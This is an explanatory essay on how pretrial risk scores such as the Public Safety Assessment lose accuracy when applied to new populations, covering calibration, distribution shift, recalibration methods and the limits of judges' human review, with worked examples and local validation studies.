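# Machine Learning Models Outside Their Training Population, and Human Review of Them in Law and Regulation

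## Predictive scores and the people who decide with them

Courts, welfare agencies, police forces and regulated professions use statistical models to predict things about individual people, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. An official receives a tool, which consists of the model, its inputs, its instructions and a score (the number or category it gives for one case). In most of these settings a person, the reviewer, still makes the decision and can accept or reject the score. Developers build the model from the records of a training population. Officials then apply it to a deployment population, often in a different place and some years later. The model can be less accurate for this new population, and the reviewer may not notice.

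### One bail decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge holds a first appearance hearing and decides whether to release the person until trial, and on what terms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and a cash bond, which the arrestee must deposit before release. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe this process in detail in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, because they ran a randomised trial of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in the county.

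In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year.

His score comes from the PSA, which the funder Arnold Ventures created in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to *Pretrial Readiness*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that now supports the tool. Only about half the cases were usable. In the rest, the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete, and nobody can record whether a jailed person would have come back to court (a problem known as selective labels). The initiative's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) names seven states among the sources (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia), plus all 94 federal judicial districts. Wisconsin is not one of the seven.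 The researchers did check the tool on another 500,000 cases from a different mix of jurisdictions, which is a harder test than using more cases from the original mix.

The PSA predicts three recorded events: a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or take similar action, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. An arrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of what the decision is about. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, points out that a judge might want to know the chance of a serious crime when the available data record arrests for any crime.

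Anyone can work out the man's scores from the points tables in the initiative's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For failure to appear, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date, and the total of four converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For new arrest, he gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the misdemeanour and one for the missed date, and the total of seven converts to a 5. He has two of the four points needed for the violence flag. His arrest score would fall from 5 to 4 on his 23rd birthday, even if nothing else changed. If the clerk's search had missed the pending charge, his arrest score would have been 3.

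Court staff in Dane County looked up these facts in online record systems. When the last digit of the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation; otherwise the judge got none. A separate formula produces the recommendation of signature or cash bond. It combines the scores with other considerations, such as the jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk, so whether scores of 4 and 5 lead to a recommendation of cash bond is partly a matter of policy.

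The judge also has information that the tool lacks. This always includes a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes adds how long the man has lived in the county, whether he works there and whether he has family nearby, and the prosecutor sometimes adds details of the arrest. The judge may then follow the recommendation or override it. In the interim figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases that came with a printout, more often towards leniency than severity.

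Suppose the judge releases the man and he misses a hearing. The court issues a warrant, and somebody may use the record of that warrant to build or test the next model.

### Ranking, calibration and error

In a hypothetical example, county A releases ten people before trial, each with a predicted chance of missing a hearing. County B, where the court sends text reminders, releases ten others with the same ten predictions.

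| Predicted chance | Missed a hearing in county A | Missed a hearing in county B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | no |
| 15% | no | no |
| 20% | no | no |
| 25% | yes | no |
| 30% | no | no |
| 40% | no | no |
| 50% | yes | no |
| 60% | yes | yes |
| 70% | no | no |
| 80% | yes | yes |

To act on the predictions, officials need a threshold, the score at which they start treating someone as high risk. Suppose county A picks 50 per cent. Four people reached that score, and three of them missed a hearing. The fourth, at 70 per cent, came to court and is a false positive. The person at 25 per cent also missed a hearing, and is a false negative because the score was below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 25 per cent would catch all four people who missed a hearing, but would raise the number of false positives from one to three (the people at 30, 40 and 70 per cent). Officials cannot work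 out the right threshold from the data, because it depends on how bad it is to hold someone who would have come back.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well scores rank people, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. County A has four people who missed a hearing and six who did not, which makes 24 such pairs. The person who missed a hearing has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or 0.79. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

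The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every prediction in the table would leave it at 0.79. Calibration measures how closely the predictions match the actual rates. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, about 40 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 40 per cent should have the outcome. Calibration is good in county A. The five lowest predictions average 20 per cent, and one of those five people missed a hearing. The five highest average 60 per cent, and three of those five missed one.

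In county B the base rate, the share of people with the outcome, is two in ten, compared with four in ten in county A. The AUC rises to 15/16, or 0.94, but calibration gets worse, because the five highest predictions still average 60 per cent and only two of those five people missed a hearing. At the 50 per cent threshold there are now two false positives instead of one. A vendor who reported only the AUC could truthfully claim that the tool did better in county B, even though the county held twice as many people who would have returned for their hearings. Ten cases are too few to prove anything, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand.

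### Tests on held-out records

Developers usually test a model on records they didn't use to build it. In an example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, developers have records of 1,000 past defendants, build the model on 500 chosen at random, and then check how well it predicts outcomes for the other 500. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in the records used to build it.

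Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out what such a test can guarantee. Assume that all the records are random draws from one probability distribution, P. The model's accuracy is the probability that it labels a new draw from P correctly, and its success rate on the test records is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, provided that nobody used those records to choose the model. With N test records, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) bounds the chance that the estimate is off by more than δ:

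Pr( |accuracy − success rate| > δ ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nδ²)

For 500 records and an error of ten percentage points, the bound is below one in ten thousand. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the model's accuracy on P. If the next defendants come from a different distribution, the inequality does not limit how far the model's accuracy on them can be from the test result. More test records from the old population do not help, since they only make the estimate of accuracy on that population more precise.

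An analogy from the Bureau of Justice Assistance illustrates the limit, perhaps unintentionally. A buyer plants 100 corn seeds, works out which sizes, colours and shapes grow best, and tries the resulting guide on 100 more. The buyer learns only which seeds grow on that property. The bureau cautions that an agency risks misusing an instrument if the instrument's developers worked from a significantly different sample.

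Distribution shift is any difference between training and deployment in who the cases are, how officials record them, or how the inputs relate to outcomes. Law creates such differences on purpose. *The Un-Modeled World* (2025) takes two conditions for machine learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, a learnable regularity and a stable context, and argues that legal environments evolve in unexpected ways. In its example, if the go champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that pieces could be captured only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had a chance to retrain.

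Bail courts face a milder version of the same problem. In the places where researchers developed and checked the PSA, the success rate for people with a score of 1 averaged about 90 per cent. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells new users that they will not know their own success rates until they have used the tool and analysed local data. The half-million extra cases make it more likely that the ranking carries over, but they do not establish the success rate in any one county, which may be far from the average.

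### Approving, watching and reviewing in bulk

The Dane County judge approves each decision, and no bond takes effect until the judge sets it. This is what most people mean by a human in the loop. But the amount of information judges have varies a good deal. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made the first release decision from paper files while also deciding whether the police had probable cause for the arrest. There was no live hearing, and no defence lawyer was present to mention the defendant's job. The judges had the charges, the police affidavit, whatever criminal history they chose to search for online and, in some cases, the PSA.

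The recommendations a tool can give can also affect what people decide. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from its risk classification tool, which by one study's estimate cut releases by half.

Some systems act unless a person stops them. A welfare agency might let a model suspend payments automatically while a supervisor watches the queue and can halt a suspension. The agency then treats the supervisor's inaction as approval, and the supervisor has to find the mistaken suspensions in a queue where most cases look fine.

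In bulk review, a person goes through many results together. The US housing department used an AI program, SweetREX, to review more than a thousand sections of its regulations. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that officials treated the program's recommendations as presumptively correct and made staff justify any disagreement in writing. SweetREX reviewed texts rather than people, but a reviewer of risk scores under the same instruction would have the same reason to agree, because only disagreement would require a written justification. A bulk reviewer who has a sample of cases and their outcomes can check calibration without redoing every decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* therefore seems to go too far in calling human review at automated scale futile on the grounds that an agency with enough staff to review every decision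 faithfully would not need the automation.

A judge who approves cases one at a time cannot easily tell whether a risk score is well calibrated. If a defendant with a predicted 60 per cent risk of missing court appears anyway, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. Poor calibration shows only in rates over many cases, and the judge sees mostly individual ones. A reviewer who checks cases in bulk can see the rates but will miss most of the individual details, such as a job or a sick parent. Either may also rely on an automated output more than the evidence justifies, a tendency known as automation bias. It is therefore not enough for a policymaker to add a human on the grounds that machines are consistent and humans are flexible. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof et al., 2023) calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".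 The paper objects that a human and a machine working together form a system with properties that neither has alone.

### Rules, standards and generalisability

In *Generalizability*, a draft that became a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Big Data Law* in 2021, Nay and Strandburg (2019) offer a framework that joins the statistical problem to the human one. They define a tool as generalisable to the extent that its outputs remain as correct as they were on the data used to create it. This depends on the training process, the available data and how predictable the outcome is. They criticise scholars for concentrating on fairness, accountability and transparency while paying generalisability little attention. Their main claim is that no fixed level of generalisability is adequate everywhere, because adequacy depends on how an institution deploys the tool, usually together with human adjudicators.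 On that view, the PSA, with the same points and weights, might be adequate in a courtroom where lawyers supply the missing facts but inadequate where the judge has only a file.

*Generalizability* connects this to the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule settles the answer in advance, such as that a driver above a certain blood-alcohol level is intoxicated. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they fit badly in some cases that their makers did not foresee. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, lets the adjudicator decide how it applies to each case. The adjudicator can adapt to unusual cases but may also treat like cases differently. Strandburg, in her own essay, describes automated assessment as "utterly rule-like" and generalisability as the technical version of the old worry that rules are too rigid.

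Legal systems often mix the two, and her examples differ in how much room they leave for judgment. Many drink-driving laws impose a rule above the alcohol threshold and allow judgment below it. Some speed-limit laws presume that anyone over the limit was driving unsafely, with exceptions for a few emergencies. Federal judges must calculate and consider the sentence recommended under the sentencing guidelines, but since *United States v. Booker* they may depart from it. A PSA recommendation works most like the guidelines.

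Strandburg argues that departing sensibly from a rule or recommendation takes more knowledge than complying with it. An official can apply an alcohol limit without knowing the reason for it, but a judge departing from a suggested sentence has to know what went into it. An adjudicator using a complex machine learning model often cannot tell whether it has already taken a fact into account. Explanations can help. She recounts a case in which a model distinguished wolves from dogs in its training photographs but failed on a larger set, because nearly all the wolves it was trained on stood in snow. After people saw an approximate explanation of the model's outputs, nearly all of them recognised that snow played a key role.

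The PSA is far easier to read than that. Under the initiative's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must show a person's result on each of the nine factors, so a judge can see that employment is not among them. The rule still fits some cases badly. The matrix guide gives the example of a person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge and will score very low. Many jurisdictions therefore tell judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges. The guide also asks jurisdictions to keep exceptions few so that they don't overshadow the rule.

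But a readable rule only helps with facts that the rule leaves out. The judge in Dane County can inspect every weight in the PSA and still not know whether a score of 5 there indicates the same risk as a 5 did in Kentucky. Strandburg notes that no computational metric for generalisability exists, because generalisability depends on cases that nobody has seen yet. That is true before deployment, but afterwards a county can validate the score locally by tracking its own defendants and counting their outcomes, provided that someone has the job of doing it.

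Nay and Strandburg explain why a human adjudicator could make up for a tool's failures, but whether adjudicators actually do so is an empirical question. Governments have largely acted on the assumption that they do. Green (2021) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight has become a centrepiece of efforts to regulate government algorithms, while some of the researchers in Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* dismiss the human in the loop as "procedural theater". Deciding who is right requires knowing why models that pass their tests fail on other people. It also requires knowing whether reviewers correct those failures, by turning wrong scores into right decisions, or conceal them, by leaving them out of the record or out of the law's reach.

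## Why a model's accuracy changes with the population

A bail tool relies on a pattern in old records, in which people with certain histories missed court at certain rates. Let x stand for the facts that the tool uses about a defendant, such as age, pending charges and past missed hearings. Let y stand for the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant misses a hearing and 0 otherwise. The distribution P in the guarantee that Grote and colleagues describe is the joint distribution of x and y, and it splits into two parts:

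P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is the distribution of facts x among the people who come before the court. P(y | x), which the tool estimates, is the chance that a person with facts x misses a hearing. Two counties can differ in either distribution, and also in how their officials record x and y. A correction that works for one of these differences can fail badly for another.

### What can differ between two counties

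Suppose the police in one county start giving citations for minor offences instead of arresting people. Judges there now see mostly people with serious charges or long records, so P(x) has changed, but a person with any given history may be just as likely to miss court as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It can lower a tool's measured performance even if every predicted probability is still correct. For example, suppose half of defendants have a 10 per cent chance of missing court, the other half have a 40 per cent chance, and the tool gives each person the correct probability. Its AUC is 0.70, counting a tie as half. If the 40 per cent group grows to nine in ten defendants, the AUC drops to 0.56, because most pairs of defendants then have the same score and the tool cannot rank them.

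A model's accuracy falls more when the new population includes people who were rare in its development data. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, in *The worst of both worlds*, discuss this as representation bias, where a model makes more errors on the kinds of cases that its development data under-represent. The Ohio Risk Assessment System is a likely example. According to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, its developers built and validated it on a small sample of Ohio defendants, and it is now used nationwide.

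The base rate can differ too. In the simplest case, a smaller share of people miss court in one county than in the other, but the mix of histories among those who miss court is the same in both counties, and so is the mix among those who attend. In symbols, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. P(y | x) also changes by a predictable amount, since any given history points to a lower risk where missing court is rarer. Wang and colleagues report that in some jurisdictions using the PSA, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data.

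The relation between inputs and outcome can change for some people and not for others. Kentucky's assessment rates defendants without a permanent address as a high risk for missing court, according to The Intercept (2020). A site manager for the Bail Project told the outlet that her homeless clients do return to court with the organisation's help. She gave no figures, but the help could plausibly lower her clients' chance of missing court while their inputs stay the same, because the tool has no input that records it.

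Finally, officials can record the same events differently. Most pretrial tools predict arrest, and *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), suggests that they are perhaps more accurately described as predicting the behaviour of law enforcement. Suppose 20 in 100 released people commit a new offence in each of two counties. If police arrest half of the offenders in one county and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates are 10 and 5 per cent.

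What an input indicates can also change with the population. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child protection staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate, draws on public assistance records. Wang and colleagues point out that these records leave out better-off people who use private insurance for services such as therapy. An empty record could therefore belong to a family without problems or to one with a private therapist, and the proportion of each will depend on the county's wealth.

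When a county records fewer failures than its tool predicted, officials cannot tell from that number alone whether the cause is more reliable defendants, a good reminder service or a less active police force.

### Overfitting is a separate problem

A model can overfit even when the population stays the same, and flexible models are more prone to it. Grote and colleagues compare a straight line with a polynomial of degree five. Moving one data point barely changes the best-fitting line but can change the best-fitting polynomial a great deal, so the polynomial is more likely to follow chance patterns in the data. In the extreme case, a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit its training records closely and fail on new ones.

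A simpler model or more records from the same population will reduce overfitting, but neither protects against distribution shift. The PSA's short points table and large training population leave very little room for overfitting, but every difference described above can still affect its accuracy.

The model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the photographs had found a real pattern, which would have held in any test photographs from the same collection. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it is easy to mistake for overfitting. A bail tool could learn a similar shortcut from courtroom numbers. If the judge in courtroom 3 issues a warrant whenever a defendant is ten minutes late, the courtroom number will predict warrants in both the training and held-out records, but will stop predicting them when that judge retires.

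### The same tool at a lower base rate

Suppose a tool flags 70 per cent of the people who will miss court and 20 per cent of those who will not. Two counties each have 1,000 defendants, and the base rate is 20 per cent in county A and 6 per cent in county B.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will miss court | 200 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 42 |
| People who will attend | 800 | 940 |
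| Of these, flagged | 160 | 188 |
| All flags | 300 | 230 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 18% |

The tool is equally good in both counties at telling people who will attend from people who won't. But a flag is right almost half the time in county A and less than one time in five in county B, only because a larger share of people in county B will attend. A judge who moved from A to B and kept treating a flag as a nearly even chance of non-attendance would greatly overestimate the risk.

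Overall accuracy does not show this. The tool is right about 780 people in county A (140 correctly flagged and 640 correctly left alone) and 794 in county B, so a vendor could report that accuracy rose from 78 to 79 per cent. A tool that flagged nobody would be more accurate in both places, with 80 per cent in county A and 94 per cent in county B. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless when the outcome is rare.

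### Recalibration

If only the base rate has changed, a county can correct the scores without rebuilding the model. The method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person with facts x will miss court:

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

The bracket containing x measures how much more common these facts are among people who miss court than among people who attend. For a flag it is 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. The other bracket is the prior odds, the odds that a person misses court before anyone looks at the facts. In county A these are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.875, which convert to the 47 per cent probability in the table.

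In county B the prior odds are 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. Converting a score from county A to county B means dividing its odds by A's prior odds of 0.25 and multiplying by B's, which is the same as multiplying by 0.255. A score of 40 per cent has odds of 0.667, which become 0.170 in county B, a probability of 14.5 per cent.

The correction does not change the AUC, but it changes how many people are above any given threshold. If county B wants to act only on people with at least a 40 per cent chance of missing court, it should set the threshold at about 72 per cent on the original scores. If it kept the old threshold of 40 per cent, it would be acting on people with a risk as low as 14.5 per cent, even though no one had decided to be stricter.

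All of this assumes that P(x | y) is the same in both places. People who miss court in B must have the same mix of histories as people who miss court in A, and the same must hold for people who attend.

Now suppose the assumption is false. In county A, 200 of the 1,000 defendants have no permanent address, and 40 per cent of them miss court, compared with 15 per cent of the other 800. In total, 200 defendants miss court, a base rate of 20 per cent. County B has the same mix of defendants and a base rate of 6 per cent, and a charity there reminds homeless defendants about their hearings and drives them to court.

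| | Missed court in county A | Recalibrated score for county B | Missed court in county B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent address (200 people) | 40% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Permanent address (800 people) | 15% | 4.3% | 6.25% |

The recalibrated scores average 6.4 per cent, close to the true 6 per cent, so checking only the average would not reveal the errors within each group. The scores for homeless defendants are nearly three times too high, the scores for everyone else are too low, and the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number cannot fix this, because it leaves the order unchanged. County B has to collect outcomes for the two groups separately and refit the model, or at least give address a different weight.

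### Importance weighting

A different method applies when the mix of cases has changed and P(y | x) has not. The county then knows what its own defendants look like but may not yet have any outcomes for them. It can reuse the old county's records by giving each one a weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose a fifth of defendants in the old county are under 23, and half are in the new one. Each old-county record of a person under 23 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and every other record gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the tool is wrong about 30 per cent of the younger group and 10 per cent of the others, its error rate in the old county is 14 per cent. The weighted error rate, 20 per cent, is the estimate for the new county. Developers can also use the weights to refit the model, so that errors in each age group count in proportion to that group's share of defendants in the new county.

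Weighting the old records only works if the populations overlap, so that every kind of person in the new county also appears in those records. If one kind is missing, the formula divides by zero. Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses people by predicted accident risk. The training data contain no drivers under 16, so no weighting of the older drivers' records can show how 14-year-olds drive.

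Thin overlap is also a problem, and it is harder to notice because the formula still gives an answer. Suppose five of the old county's 5,000 records are for people with no permanent address, and a fifth of the new county's defendants have none. Each of those five records gets a weight of 200, so a fifth of the estimate depends on five people. The 5,000 records now have an effective sample size of about 123, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). Overlap can fail even within a single county, because nobody has outcomes for the kinds of people judges always jailed.

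### What a causal diagram adds

Importance weighting requires the analyst to assume that P(y | x) is the same in both populations, which the analyst cannot check from the old records. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of causal transportability requires a more specific assumption, which the analyst states by drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every place where the two populations might differ. The analyst then uses a set of rules to determine whether a result from one population can be applied to the other, and which new measurements this would require. Sometimes the rules show that no calculation from the available data is enough.

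Suppose recorded missed hearings are twice as common in the new county's files as in the old one's. People there may really miss more hearings, in which case a recorded missed hearing means the same thing in both counties and the analyst can reweight the records. Or clerks in the new county may record a missed hearing whenever someone arrives late. The record is then weaker evidence about the person, and reweighting would treat occasional lateness as a history of absconding. The distribution of x is the same under both explanations, so the analyst can tell them apart only by knowing how the clerks work, and drawing the diagram requires the analyst to state that knowledge.

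The theory also covers the effects of actions, such as whether text reminders that worked in one county would work in another. A risk score doesn't measure whether reminders work, although a court that wants people to return might care more about that than about the score.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to draw the diagram correctly. Grote and colleagues note that causal methods for anticipating shift have been proven to work only under stylised conditions, and that people often don't fully understand the causes at work in their field. They expect developers to proceed by trial and error in practice, using knowledge of the field, tests on outside data and repeated retraining. If a county's officials can't explain why its files differ from another county's, I expect a diagram to do little more than show which facts are missing.

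### When the law changes

The two populations can also be the same place before and after a reform. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), an article on risk assessment and bail reform, John Logan Koepke and David Robinson describe "zombie predictions" made by tools trained on records from before a reform but used after it. If the reform introduces text reminders or help with transport, people with the same histories become more likely to return to court. The tool's training records predate this change, so it overstates their risk.

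The overall failure rate can hide the problem. Suppose that before a reform, judges released 800 people who each had a 10 per cent chance of missing court and jailed 200 who would each have had a 40 per cent chance if released. The reform releases everyone and adds reminders, which cut the two risks to 8 and 30 per cent. The share of released people who miss court rises from 10 to 12.4 per cent, although every individual's risk has fallen. The old tool would predict 16 per cent. An official who saw only the rising rate might wrongly conclude that the reform had failed and that the tool's high risk estimates for the people previously jailed had been correct.

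Tools are often introduced alongside reforms, which makes it hard to avoid training them on records from the old system. When New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017, it also required judges to consider an algorithmic risk assessment (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Nobody could have trained a tool on records from the new system, because it had only just begun. Liu and colleagues add that introducing a tool and a reform together makes it difficult to separate their effects.

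Deploying a tool can also shift the distribution it is applied to, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, uses D(θ) for the distribution that officials encounter after they deploy a model with parameters θ. Developers chose θ to fit the original distribution, so it is probably no longer the best choice for D(θ).

Suppose a tool correctly gives a group of defendants a 40 per cent chance of missing court, the court responds by arranging lifts for them, and only 15 per cent miss. The prediction now looks wrong because the court used it to prevent absences. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes this paradox for students at risk of not graduating. If developers retrain the tool on the new records, it will rate these people at 15 per cent. The court might then stop arranging lifts, and the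 rate would return to 40 per cent. Retraining is the usual remedy for an outdated model, but here it introduces an error unless the records show who got a lift.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A model rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. They also cite research that an intervention can raise the risk it responds to: setting a higher bail amount because of a prediction of reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely, which helps make the prediction come true.

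People may also change their answers. One input to COMPAS, a commercial tool used in courts across the United States, is whether defendants agree that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up" to send them a message. A defendant who knows how the answer counts can easily give a different one, which makes the answer less predictive than it was in the training records.

### The case against predictive optimisation

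Wang and colleagues argue that these problems are reasons to object to predictive optimisation in general. They define it as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. A points table like the PSA is a borderline case, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some models are simple enough to resemble hand-written rules.

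They argue that distribution shift comes with this kind of use and that engineering cannot remove it. Agencies and companies use tools in places that did not supply the training data, and even a very broad training population leaves some places far from the average. Developers usually have outcomes only for people who were already selected. The lender Upstart, for example, learns about repayment only from people who got loans. If a problem is important enough for an agency to want a tool, the agency is probably already acting on it, and its records reflect those actions. After deployment, the tool's decisions change who turns up. A group that a hiring tool assesses badly may stop applying, which leaves even fewer examples for improving the tool. Any test of accuracy therefore uses data that differ systematically from the real setting.

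Shift is one of the paper's seven objections, which also include the use of proxy outcomes and the difficulty of contesting a decision. Wang and colleagues check all seven against eight deployed tools and find at least partial evidence in every case. They conclude that such tools are presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers and agencies should have to justify a tool before using it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

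The evidence is weaker than that makes it sound. "Partial" evidence can mean a finding about a closely related application or the authors' own analysis, so some of the eight tools have not been tested directly on some of the points. Even if nobody can know a tool's accuracy in advance, decisions may be no worse with the tool than without it, because judges also learn from past defendants. A judge whose sense of who absconds comes from the years before text reminders will overstate risk for the same reason that an old tool does and, unlike the tool's estimates, the judge's can't be corrected by multiplying them by 0.255.

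The best reply to Wang and colleagues, though not written as one, is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), in which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that human decision-makers often rank cases badly. In New York City data, judges jailed about 10 per cent of a large group of defendants who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of another group whose predictable risk of failure was as high as four in five. In a simulation they cite, letting an algorithm decide could cut pretrial detention by up to 40 per cent with no increase in crime or missed hearings. A tool could therefore lose a good deal of accuracy when the population changes and still do better than unaided judges.

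New York also shows how much rebuilding a tool can change its recommendations. When the researchers ran the city's 2003 tool on more recent data, it recommended release for 31.7 per cent of Black defendants and 41.1 per cent of white defendants. The replacement recommended release for about 84 per cent of each group. Its designers had set it to release as many people as possible without raising the failure rate. Some of the gap must come from that choice of threshold, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the change in population, but they suggest that the old tool was far stricter than the city's recent defendants warranted. One of the researchers runs the centre that built the replacement, and the new tool's formal evaluation was still under way when they wrote.

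Ludwig and colleagues also object to judging algorithms as a single category, which they compare to asking about the cost-effectiveness of "drugs". They limit their claims to algorithms that are carefully built, fit policymakers' aims and ideally have been rigorously evaluated, and they call for more research and development instead of immediate expansion. Their position is closer to Wang and colleagues' demand for prior justification than the two papers' titles suggest. The two groups still disagree about how often a developer could meet that demand and which alternatives the tool must outperform. Besides the unaided judge, Wang and colleagues mention simpler formulas that people can work out by hand, and helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted absence.

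I think the objection about shift is strong against a tool that a county buys and never checks, and much weaker against one that a city builds from its own records and keeps up to date. New York had software engineers to link state, court and pretrial records, and data scientists to train the candidate models. Many places have nothing comparable. Liu and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, observe that jurisdictions without the data or staff to train a model must take a public one or buy from a vendor. Developers have usually built that model for a different population, task or setting, so many of its users cannot rely on the reported performance to predict how well it will work for them.

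## What tests in new places have found

Researchers have tested the PSA on local records in counties from Georgia to Washington State, and have done the same for several prison and probation tools. The results vary a good deal by tool and place.

### The PSA in Kentucky and Albuquerque

The PSA had a better chance of transferring to new places than most tools. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that developers built most earlier pretrial tools with data from a single county, while the PSA's developers used data from about 300 jurisdictions.

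In Kentucky, the pretrial risk assessment tool's AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.70. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, a 2021 study found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new arrests, and 0.57 for violence. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) quote both sets of figures in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*.

The PSA's training data came from seven states, including Kentucky but not New Mexico, which could explain some of the gap. Bernalillo County also uses the PSA only for felony cases, and a narrower range of defendants is harder to rank. But that can't fully explain the gap, because two other New Mexico districts had AUCs of about 0.70 for missed court in a sample of felony cases.

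Bernalillo's results also changed between tests. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) repeated the test on 22,387 cases from 2017 to 2023 and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. The best of the three was almost level with Kentucky's. A test measures a tool in one place over one period, so a later test in the same place may produce a different result.

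In the 2024 study, the score was also only weakly related to missing court, with a correlation of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. One of its inputs, missed hearings in the past two years, had a correlation of 0.22 on its own, so a judge who knew only that fact would have had most of the score's predictive information.

The labels researchers attach to these numbers aren't much help because they are inconsistent. Severson and colleagues use benchmarks on which an AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 is "fair" and anything above 0.71 is "good". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* calls 0.65 "good" in its summary of a test in Fulton County, Georgia.

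### Two districts in New Mexico

New Mexico has extended the PSA to 12 of its 13 judicial districts, and in December 2025 Severson and colleagues published the first test of it across several districts. The state's courts gave the researchers 53,268 cases from six districts, of which they could use 10,872, all from two districts.

Most of the data loss came from the jails. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5 per cent of cases, and many of the others were handwritten or badly scanned. Without a release date, researchers cannot tell whether a defendant could have missed a hearing. The four districts that dropped out include the largest, with almost 16,000 assessments, and nobody knows how well the PSA works there.

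| | First District | Thirteenth District |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,619 | 8,253 |
| Appeared in court | 65.0% | 78.9% |
| No new arrest or charge | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| AUC, missed court | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| AUC, new arrest or charge | 0.682 | 0.666 |
| AUC, violence flag | 0.611 | 0.574 |

The PSA ranked people about equally well in both districts, but 35 per cent of defendants missed court in the First District (around Santa Fe) and only 21 per cent in the Thirteenth. For the scores to be equally well calibrated in both, defendants in the First District would need much higher scores.

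People assessed in the First District had higher scores on average than those in the Thirteenth (3.15 against 2.66), but this would explain only part of the 14-percentage-point gap between the districts' court appearance rates. Severson and colleagues give outcomes by score only for the two districts together. Of people with a score of 1, 90.0 per cent appeared in court, compared with 48.5 per cent of those with a 6. On average, the appearance rate dropped by about nine percentage points for each extra point of score, so a half-point difference in mean scores would account for only four or five percentage points of the gap.

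This calculation is rough because the averages include people who are not in the outcome data, but it suggests that a score of 3 indicates a higher risk in Santa Fe than in the Thirteenth District. The reason could be differences in the defendants, how long they waited for trial, their supervision or how clerks recorded absences.

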